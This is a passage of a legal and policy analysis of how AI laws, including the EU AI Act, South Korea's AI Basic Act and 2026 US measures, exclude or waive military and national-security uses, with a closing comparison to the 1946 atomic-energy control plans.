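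The Act normally applies to providers and users abroad if people in the EU use their system's output. The third sentence lifts this rule for systems that nobody has sold or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for military, defence or national-security purposes. An American system running in Virginia could therefore send target lists to a European headquarters without anyone at either end having to comply with the Act.

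The second and third sentences mention only AI systems, although other paragraphs of Article 2, including the one on scientific research, also mention models. On a literal reading, a company that sells a frontier model to a European army must therefore still meet the Act's duties for models. It could argue from the first sentence that supplying the army lies outside Union law. That argument would be somewhat stronger for a company supplying an intelligence agency, since the first sentence mentions national security but not defence. The gap probably makes little difference in practice, because a company with a frontier model nearly always sells it to civilians too and must meet the duties anyway.

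The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 2 but left the military exclusion unchanged. It rewrote the paragraphs on product safety and data protection and added one about overlapping rules. In the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, the exclusion has the same three sentences as before.

### The official reasons and the negotiations

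The legislators give their reasons in recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*). Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. For national security, the legislators cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security each member state's sole responsibility. They also cite the agencies' operational needs and the national rules that already govern those agencies. For defence, they cite the same article and the special character of national and common EU defence policy. They add that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities.

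That last reason is reasonable for weapons on a battlefield, where the laws of war restrict whom an army may attack and how. It is much weaker for training a model, because international law barely addresses it. The closest rule is probably Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that studies or develops a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful. Each state does this review itself, and a general-purpose model is not obviously a weapon.

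The treaty argument is stronger, and it also limits how much anyone can infer from the clause. The EU could not have fully regulated its members' intelligence agencies even if every legislator had wanted to. National parliaments do not face that limit. The French or German parliament could apply a ban on frontier training to its own army, so the AI Act is only weak evidence about whether it would.

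Still, the treaties don't fully explain the clause, because negotiators broadened it. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems developed or used "exclusively for military purposes". Later that year, as chair of the Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate, Slovenia circulated a compromise text that added national security. The Council's final position of December 2022 added defence and applied the exclusion to any type of entity. The European Parliament kept to the Commission's narrower wording. Article 2(3), which the two sides agreed at the end of their negotiations, gave the governments most of what they wanted but kept the word "exclusively".

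France appears to have pressed hardest for broad security exemptions. The journalists' consortium Investigate Europe, which obtained records of closed Council meetings, reported in January 2025 that the French government had led the campaign and that several other governments had supported it.

Civil-society groups objected early. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) proposed a counter-amendment to the Slovenian text and said that even the term "military" was unclear. The EU's defence policy includes peacekeeping, conflict prevention, post-war stabilisation and helping other countries fight terrorism, and ECNL asked whether the exclusion would cover all of these.

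The later criticism was mostly about national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) reports that ECNL, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology feared governments would stretch the exclusion to cover intrusive systems elsewhere, for example at borders. This is easier because the member states have no common definition of national security. Vogiatzoglou also points to the Pegasus affair, in which governments invoked national security to avoid EU oversight of their use of phone-hacking software.

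These critics wanted to protect people whom an AI system might watch or misjudge. The debate hardly covered the danger that a government might secretly build an uncontrollable AI system, as might be expected for a law about products, so nobody has really tested the exclusion against that objection.

### A defence model on loan to the police

Suppose an EU country's defence ministry uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model in its own data centre, and later lends the model to the national police.

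1. *Training.* Article 2(8) leaves out research, testing and development before anybody sells a model or puts it into service. The ministry has no duties under the Act at this point, and a private company doing the same work would have hardly any either.

2. *Use by the ministry.* The ministry builds a planning system around the model and gives it to the general staff. This is an exclusively military use, so the second sentence of Article 2(3) keeps the system outside the Act. The duties on models don't arise, because the ministry has not placed the model on the market.

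3. *The loan.* Detectives start using the system to judge how reliable pieces of evidence are. Their purpose is law enforcement, and under recital 24 that brings the system within the Act even if the loan is temporary. The police must make sure that it complies, unless it already does. The Act's bans apply to them at once. They may not, for instance, use the system to predict that someone will commit a crime from that person's profile alone. Judging evidence is a high-risk use, with duties of risk management, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and systems already in service by then get a further grace period.

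4. *Continued military use.* The general staff can go on using the same system while the police have it. Recital 24 is explicit that a system's falling under the Act for one purpose does not restrict its use for defence.

The model inside the system is a harder case. Since August 2025 the provider of a general-purpose model has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models above 10^25 FLOP the provider must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply only if the model is placed on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. One ministry lending software to another is probably not a commercial activity, in which case nobody would owe these duties for this model.

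A strict regulator could reply by citing recital 97, under which a provider is treated as placing its model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The ministry would answer that a recital cannot broaden a definition in the articles. Its case would be much weaker if it charged the police a fee or licensed the model to hospitals through a state-owned company.

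The police would also have trouble complying with the high-risk rules in practice, because they would need to know how the ministry trained and tested the model, and the ministry might have classified that information. Their supervisor would normally be a data-protection authority, which has no power to inspect the defence ministry. Each member state also decides whether regulators can fine public bodies. On paper the police are fully bound by the rules, but the ministry, which made the most important decisions about the model, has no obligations under them.

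### Models without a single purpose

"Exclusively" is a workable test for a missile's guidance software, which has no other use, but it works badly for a general-purpose model that can plan a supply convoy and mark school essays without retraining. Nobody can tell from the model itself, or from the data centre that trained it, whether it is meant for military or civilian use. The evidence has to come from contracts, user lists and officials' stated intentions, any of which can change after training.

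Under Recital 24, a system that a provider sells to both the army and civilians is within the Act, and the provider must make it comply. If a provider sells a system for civilian purposes and an army then uses it, with or without changes, the army's use is outside the Act. The recital's opening sentence omits the article's word "exclusively", which could suggest a broader exclusion, but the article is the binding text.

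A supplier with both national-security and police customers can build one system that complies with the AI Act and sell it to all of them, because the army may use the compliant version too. It needs a second, non-compliant version only if the army wants something that the Act would forbid or burden. Vogiatzoglou's prediction that the exclusion will force such suppliers to develop at least two versions therefore seems too strong. Vogiatzoglou is more persuasive in concluding that the exclusion might be more of a "power play" than something governments use much, since national-security agencies mostly lack the money and capacity to build such systems without industry, and a product made solely to escape the Act may not be profitable.

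The boundary between national security and ordinary policing is just as hard to draw. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. As Vogiatzoglou notes, EU law defines public security, which the exclusion does not cover, in nearly the same words. To distinguish the two, the court treats a threat to national security as serious and present or foreseeable, and the risk to public security as general and permanent. A judge can apply that distinction to a particular wiretap, but an engineer can't use it to decide how to build a system that will be in use for ten years.

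### How the Court of Justice narrows such exclusions

The 2020 ruling came after La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, challenged French rules that made telecoms and internet companies store data about everyone's communications. Several governments argued that the rules served national security and so fell outside EU law. The court disagreed and held, in Vogiatzoglou's summary, that the national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity, and that EU law applies once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. On the same day, the court ruled the same way on a British law that made telecoms companies hand bulk data to GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies.

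EU law can also apply to defence. In 2021 the court considered an overtime claim by a former Slovenian soldier who had regularly stood guard. It held that the EU's limits on working hours could cover routine guard duty, though not military operations or operational training. The French government, among others, was furious. If EU law can limit a soldier's guard hours, the phrase "outside the scope of Union law" in the first sentence of Article 2(3) covers less than a defence minister might assume.

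An exception limited to government bodies would be of little use for frontier AI, since most governments would depend on contractors for it. The member governments evidently saw this danger in the ruling, and in 2021 they put an exclusion covering both public and private bodies into their version of the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on confidential communications. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but by then almost the same wording had become law in the AI Act.

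According to Vogiatzoglou, Article 2(3) arguably contradicts the court's case law, which has the rank of primary law and would override the Act. This is probably too hopeful. In 2020 the court interpreted an existing directive and rejected the claim that national security puts a subject beyond the EU's power. Legislators can still choose not to regulate something within their power, and the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" looks like such a choice. The court has long interpreted security exceptions strictly, so it would more likely enforce the word "exclusively" and require a real threat to national security than strike out the words that protect contractors. Until someone brings a case, the Commission and national authorities will decide how far the exclusion goes, and their decisions may well differ from country to country.

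Other EU law still applies in the meantime. Data-protection law has its own national-security exception, but the 2020 ruling limits it to purely governmental processing. Vogiatzoglou's reading is that if a private company had collected the personal data in a ministry's training set, for example by copying it from the web, the ministry would still have to respect data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Projects with EU research funding, including from the European Defence Fund, must also comply with EU law. A determined privacy regulator could delay a military training run and embarrass the ministry, but data-protection law does not prohibit training a powerful model as such.

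### Security and defence in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention obliges its parties to ensure that activities throughout the "lifecycle" of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The lifecycle includes design and development, so in principle the convention applies at an earlier stage than the AI Act does.

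Article 3 of the convention treats national security and national defence separately. Under its second paragraph, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that it conducts them consistently with international law, including human-rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. A state may therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, but its older obligations continue if it doesn't. The explanatory report lists some of these obligations, including the European Convention on Human Rights. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify because the human-rights convention has no general exclusion for national security.

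The fourth paragraph excludes matters relating to national defence from the convention, with no condition attached and without the word "exclusively". This is mostly because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already barred it from dealing with national defence, which left the drafters little choice. But the exclusion is convenient for a government choosing where to put a frontier programme, because a programme under the defence ministry is outside the convention entirely, while one under the intelligence service remains subject to at least a reminder about human rights and democracy.

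Article 3 also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So the convention would barely affect a training run even without its exemptions for security and defence.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is a better test than either European text because its National Assembly chose to exclude the country's army and intelligence agencies from its AI law. The Assembly has full power over both, and no treaty or founding statute required it to exclude them.

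The Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, it took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its enforcement decree, the executive's detailed rules. It is a light law that bans no kind of AI. The article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) include 17 articles on building up the AI industry and 10 on ethics and trust. The act's main duties are to label AI-generated content, to take precautions with "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending, and to manage the risks of very large models. The science ministry's draft of the decree set the threshold for those models at 10^26 FLOP. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, and the government has promised not to impose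 fines for at least the first year.

Article 4 of South Korea's AI law excludes AI for national defence or national security, as a presidential decree specifies. English versions differ on whether an important word is "or" or "and". A summary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, describes AI "developed or used solely" for these purposes, while Chambers and Partners' *A New Era for AI* has "developed and used exclusively". The difference probably comes from the Korean original, which joins the two verbs with a raised dot that can mean either "and" or "or".

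This matters for the loan to the police because the Korean act, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), classes analysing faces or fingerprints for criminal investigations as a high-impact use. If "or" is right, a system the defence ministry developed solely for defence would stay outside the act even after detectives began matching suspects' faces with it. If "and" is right, the police use would bring the system under the act, as it would under the EU's. The government's summary, in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to AI "used solely" for defence or security, which slightly favours the narrower exclusion.

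The executive also decides what counts as defence and national-security work, because the act leaves this to the decree. Article 2 of the draft decree specified what qualifies, but accounts of the final version conflict. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) describes a signed text that covers only matters such as starting dates. If the second account were right and no other decree filled the gap, the exclusion would have nothing to apply to. That would be odd, so the first account seems more likely. In either case, a president can widen the exclusion by amending a decree, without the Assembly's approval.

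Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* that the exclusion for defence and national security was added late, when the National Assembly's science committee merged 19 bills into one after only two subcommittee meetings. They state that the National Intelligence Service had asked for the exclusion, but they cite no document for this. They also belong to digital-rights groups and other civic organisations and call the clause "toxic", so their account calls for some caution, although such a request from an intelligence service would not be surprising.

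Earlier that December, President Yoon Suk-yeol had declared martial law and sent soldiers into the National Assembly, which impeached him for it. Less than two weeks after the impeachment, the same legislators exempted the army and the intelligence service from South Korea's main AI law, without any dispute between the parties. They had unusually strong reason to be suspicious of a military exclusion, but they seem to have regarded the act as industrial policy and not to have thought much about the clause.

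South Korea's intelligence service lobbied for an exemption from the act even though the act was weak. It imposed few duties, such as a labelling rule, and the fines were trivial, at $21,000. Most of its provisions applied to businesses that supply AI to others, not to a spy agency using its own model. The service would presumably lobby much harder against a ban on the most useful models it could build.

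The government told critics that separate legislation should deal with defence and security. Chang and colleagues were unsure when that legislation would come, and thought the Assembly should have covered these systems in the meantime and passed a special law later if one proved necessary. On 27 January 2026, five days after the AI Basic Act took effect, 33 members of the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed an Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). It would create a legal framework for defence AI, but also a national strategy for developing it.

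The Korean ministry supported its exclusion with a short note that the EU's AI Act also has one. The EU had a constitutional reason for leaving national security to its member states. South Korea followed the precedent without having that reason, which shows that such clauses can spread to countries where the original justification doesn't apply.

### What happens if a ban borrows the clause

The AI Act's strongest provisions are its outright bans, and even these cover selling a system, putting it into service or using it, but not developing it. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus added bans on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The legislators wrote in a recital that this should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate such images. They also made an exception to the ban on systems that make child sexual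 abuse material where national law gives a "without right" defence, for example to authorities investigating crimes.

The AI Act comes closest to regulating development by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 FLOP, which can happen before training ends. The provider only has to send the notice and can continue training.

A military exclusion does limited damage to laws like these. The AI Act protects a job applicant from a biased hiring program, and an army's use of an untested program to plan convoys doesn't weaken that protection. Legislators could therefore grant the exclusion and still achieve their aim. A ban on frontier training is different because one exempt laboratory could defeat its purpose. A government that accepted this could exempt its army from the AI Act but not from the ban without contradicting itself.

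The three exclusions come from laws on sale and use, so they are weak evidence about a ban on development if ministers weigh each exclusion against the law's purpose. They are fairly strong evidence if drafters add such clauses by habit or because an agency asks. The Korean case and the EU's reuse of wording from one draft law in another both suggest habit and request. A ban would get far more attention than either law did, which might break the habit, but it would also give the agencies far more reason to ask for an exclusion.

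A ban on private frontier training would also change companies' commercial incentives. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone will build AI solely for national security, because the large civilian market makes it cheaper to comply with the law and sell to everybody. The ban would abolish that market for new frontier models. If it copied the wording of Article 2(3), the defence ministry would be the only lawful customer in the country, and every company able to train such a model would want to describe its work as exclusively military. A court could object if the model later appeared in the company's civilian products, but by then the company would already have trained it.

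## American defence and intelligence agencies under the AI rules of 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Seven weeks later the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, was reportedly using Anthropic's most powerful model. Legislators wrote the European and Korean exclusions to keep agencies out of a law from the start, whereas the Anthropic ban already applied to the NSA, which apparently wanted the product anyway.

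Most other American rules and proposals of 2026 would not stop an agency from training a frontier model. The White House's safety accord applies to companies, and a separate policy encourages national-security agencies to adopt AI faster. A few bills would bind the military, but the most relevant one would restrict how the military uses AI, and the Defense Secretary could waive those restrictions.

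### The order to remove Anthropic's products

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", as reported in Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

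Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. A few days later he declared the company a risk to national security. He barred the department's contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

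The legal basis was narrower than the announcement. On 3 March Hegseth made a formal determination under section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, which covers supply-chain risks in federal purchasing. Federal law describes such a risk mainly as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a product. In Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the official notice covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers also concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

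In a memo on 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's AI from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using it in their work for the department, CBS News reported. The memo allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for activities that were critical to national security and had "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Only Davies could grant an exemption, and a unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

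The ban softened a little within a month. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo written by Davies, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the ban applied to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview, a new model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. One source said its use was spreading elsewhere in the department too. At the time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

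The NSA did not respond to Axios and gave no reasons. Other organisations with access were mostly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The NSA helps to protect the government's classified networks, so it would have had good reason to do the same. General Rudd's reported remark about Mythos and classified systems also suggests this use. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that is good at finding weaknesses would help with that.

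It is also unclear whether the NSA was breaking the ban. The phase-out period had five months left, and Davies may have granted an exemption. But Security Boulevard describes the phase-out as a concession for systems that agencies had already integrated, and Mythos Preview was new, so the concession does not seem to cover it.

The White House later cut off parts of the NSA from the successor model, Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The word "parts" suggests that others kept access. The NSA's access seems to have depended more on what the White House would tolerate than on the terms of the February order.

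The Pentagon stood by its blacklisting of Anthropic after a judge ruled against it. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. She saw no sign of a real fear of sabotage, since the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with the company straight after the ban and the government was still discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that had suggested otherwise (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

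On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewing the determination under section 4713 directly, upheld it with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). When the same court refused in April to suspend the label, the judges were unwilling to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court that defers this much over a purchasing decision would probably defer at least as much over a secret training programme, unless a statute clearly covered the programme.

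### What a purchasing ban can show

The Pentagon wrote an exemption into its ban within a week. The exemption applies when there is no viable alternative. The best model of the day can nearly always meet this condition, because a frontier model is by definition ahead of the alternatives. A similar exemption in a ban on frontier training might sound strict but still allow the models the ban was meant to stop.

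The case also shows how easily the executive can relax a ban it made itself. Davies could extend the deadline with a memo and sign an exemption for a unit. The executive order that Miotti suggests as a first national cap would have the same weakness. Only Congress could change a deadline set by statute, unless the statute let an official do so.

The case is limited evidence about a safety ban, though. This was a ban on buying from one company, and its stated purpose was to protect the military's supplies. One agency's use of Mythos did not defeat that purpose, whereas one exempt laboratory could defeat a ban on building superintelligence. If the judge was right about the government's motives, officials did not believe the stated reason for the ban, so they had little reason to obey it when it became inconvenient. Officials who thought a model might escape everyone's control would have a much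 better reason to avoid it.

There is also some evidence on the other side. Hegseth was willing to lose a model his department valued rather than let a supplier restrict its use. The Pentagon wanted control as well as capability, and a government that wants both has a reason to train its own models.

### Safety rules for companies

On 29 September 2026, the day of the Pentagon's extended deadline, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI, so the title is no guide to the accord's scope.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

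1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
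4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the above.

None of this places a duty on an agency. As written, the fourth layer could not apply to an agency like the NSA, which has no board of directors. If a signatory trained a model for the NSA, it would presumably still be bound by all four layers, but its outside auditor would need security clearances, and the US government, which the NSA is part of, decides who gets them.

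The accord creates no legal requirements for the companies either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised industry self-regulation. The accord does mention that laws or regulations might follow. If Congress turned the four layers into a statute without changing whom they apply to, the statute would cover companies but not the government, even if nobody asked for an exemption.

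Amodei called the accord only "a start" and proposed much stronger rules two months later. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for frontier laboratories, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a risky training run, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

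These provisions would impose duties on the laboratories and give powers to the government. A defence laboratory would have the same duties only if the eventual statute counted it as a frontier laboratory, and even then the government would decide whether to block its own training run. The Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, uses the phrase "no person or entity", which a court could interpret broadly enough to cover an agency.

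Proposals understandably concentrate on companies, which train all the leading American models. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz, calls the United States one of the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate". Leaving out an agency that trains no frontier models barely weakens a law that makes private development safer. The omission would matter more under a ban on private training, because the agencies would lose their suppliers.

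### A separate policy for national-security systems

American agencies already work under two sets of AI rules, one for ordinary government systems and another for national security. Trump set out the current national-security rules in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national-security role.

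The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI. Agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source models, and they have 120 days to revise their purchasing so that staff can quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. If a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, agencies may "develop AI technologies internally". Trump did not limit the size or abilities of these internal models, or require an agency to get outside approval before training one.

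Some other provisions would help an agency that wanted to use this permission. Within 90 days, officials must draw up a plan for access to advanced computing, including highly secure facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Agencies are to use special hiring and pay rules to attract AI specialists, and to share data and models with one another. These measures fall well short of a frontier training programme, and the computing plan may be mostly about running models that companies have trained. But secure computing and specialist staff are among the first things such a programme would need.

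The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllability" means that people can monitor and correct a system. It also bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance or building ideological bias into it, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for this. These requirements are sensible for a system that an agency is about to adopt, but they give less protection against a dangerous training run, because the agency that wants the model also judges whether it can control the model.

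The new policy also brings testing in-house, Nguyen writes. Under Biden, frontier models went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, for voluntary testing. Now the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence are to write the standard testing methods. Both probably understand the military uses better than a civilian institute would, but they work for the same people who want the models.

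Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this, because part of the policy is in a classified annex and the memorandum creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who assesses the memorandum alongside Nguyen, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits and approves of the emphasis on human accountability. He worries about whether the administration will follow its own rules, or those that Congress sets. Both he and Nguyen want Congress to play a larger role, and Nguyen would write the policy's main elements into the annual defence and intelligence bills.

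### Waivers and exclusions

Some senators have proposed rules for the military itself, including Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act and Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. Slotkin's bill would stop the Defense Department from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and from using it to launch a nuclear weapon. The first two bans resemble the limits that Anthropic had tried to keep in its contract.

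These bills are evidence that legislators can write AI rules for the military. But Slotkin's prohibitions restrict how AI is used, so the department could train a model of any size without breaking them. Her bill would also let the Defense Secretary grant waivers.

Under an exclusion clause like Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, the law never applies to the excluded military activity, so no official has to make or record a decision. A waiver leaves the law in force until a named official lifts it, usually for a particular case and on stated conditions. A committee of Congress or a later administration can then ask that official why they signed the waiver.

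How useful this is depends on the conditions attached. Trump's memorandum sets fairly strict conditions for exceptions to a different rule, which tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, for example by keeping the power to switch off a system that the military relies on. An agency head may make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must personally report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The reports stay inside the White House, so these conditions restrain the agencies but not the president. American law on chemical weapons goes further and lets the president refuse an international inspection.

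Time limits also work less well for training than for use. When a waiver for an autonomous weapon expires, the army has to stop using the weapon in that way, but a model trained under a waiver still exists after the waiver ends. A year is long enough to train a frontier model, so a defence laboratory might need only one year-long exception. A waiver from a training ban would do little to limit a laboratory unless its terms covered what happens to the model afterwards and an outside body approved it before the run started.

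Waivers can become routine too. In 1995 Congress ordered the State Department to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, but let the president suspend the penalty for six months at a time to protect national security. Presidents of both parties did so for nearly two decades, and the embassy stayed where it was while the law remained in force. Repeated waivers could easily make a ban on military AI training just as ineffective.

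Even so, a waiver is much better than an exclusion for anyone who wants the ban to hold. Other governments could ask whether the Defense Secretary had signed one, and a false answer would be a lie about a specific document. Under an exclusion, the training would be lawful from the start, so there would be no waiver to ask about. If a ban could pass only with some concession to the Pentagon, a narrow waiver that Congress had to approve would do the least damage.

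### The military's interest in a frontier model of its own

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" was part of an AI strategy he issued in January 2026. He wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He set up a board that could waive internal rules that blocked this, unless a statute required them. He also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

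That judgement is nearly the opposite of the one behind a ban on superintelligence. If the department still holds that view when Congress debates a ban, it will almost certainly ask for an exemption. Under the strategy, though, the Pentagon relies on companies to build frontier models and tries to get them to soldiers sooner. The strategy doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to train its own.

The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which Trump signed in December 2025, tells the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. The committee must study which technologies might lead to AGI, how far adversaries have got, and how the department could adopt such systems while people keep the ability to override them. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Congress thus asked the military to prepare for AGI less than a year before Sanders and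 Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. The committee could still conclude that the military should not have such a system, which would be compatible with a ban, but this is unlikely because Congress told it to plan for adoption.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, with long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The recommendation was not binding, and Congress has not set up such a programme. But if private frontier training were banned, the prospect of such contracts would give the companies as much reason as the Pentagon to lobby for an exemption.

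## Atomic energy after 1945: a private ban and a failed international monopoly

On 14 June 1946 the United States offered to hand atomic energy over to an international monopoly. Seven weeks later it banned American companies from owning the material for bombs. The offer and the ban are the closest precedents for the two halves of a scheme like MAGIC. The international monopoly was never created. The domestic ban took effect and covered the armed forces and every other federal agency except one, but within a few years the United States had far more atomic bombs than before.

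### An international owner for dangerous work

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful purposes. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, led them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was the best-known member. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

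The consultants unanimously rejected the most obvious plan, a treaty banning atomic bombs with inspectors to enforce it. Most of the steps in peaceful and military work are the same, so a country with a civilian programme would always be fairly close to a bomb, and its rivals would have little more than its promise not to build one. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job. The inspectors would also need to do their own research, because they could not search effectively for a factory that used a process they had never heard of.

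They instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous work itself. It would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and would spread its plants among several countries so that no country gained too much if the arrangement collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Countries and companies could continue safe work under licence.

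Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented a tougher version to the UN commission in June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that the Authority manage or own all dangerous activities and have the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives. Violators would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to the Authority to the extent its work required.

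Baruch also gave a good argument for allowing only one developer. If nobody else may do dangerous work, any such work that inspectors find elsewhere is an "unambiguous danger signal", and they don't have to establish its purpose. An exemption for national armies would have removed this advantage, because a military plant would then have been legal.

### Who would give up what, and when

The plan contained no permanent self-exemption. Once it was fully working, no state would own atomic weapons, including the United States. Until then the United States would keep its bombs. Barnard and colleagues left the exact timetable to negotiation, but the order was roughly this:

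1. The United States discloses enough theory for other governments to judge the plan.
2. The Authority starts work and takes control of uranium and thorium, the raw materials, around the world.
3. It takes over the production plants, builds others abroad and receives the industrial know-how.
4. It begins research on explosives, and only then does it need to know how to build a bomb.

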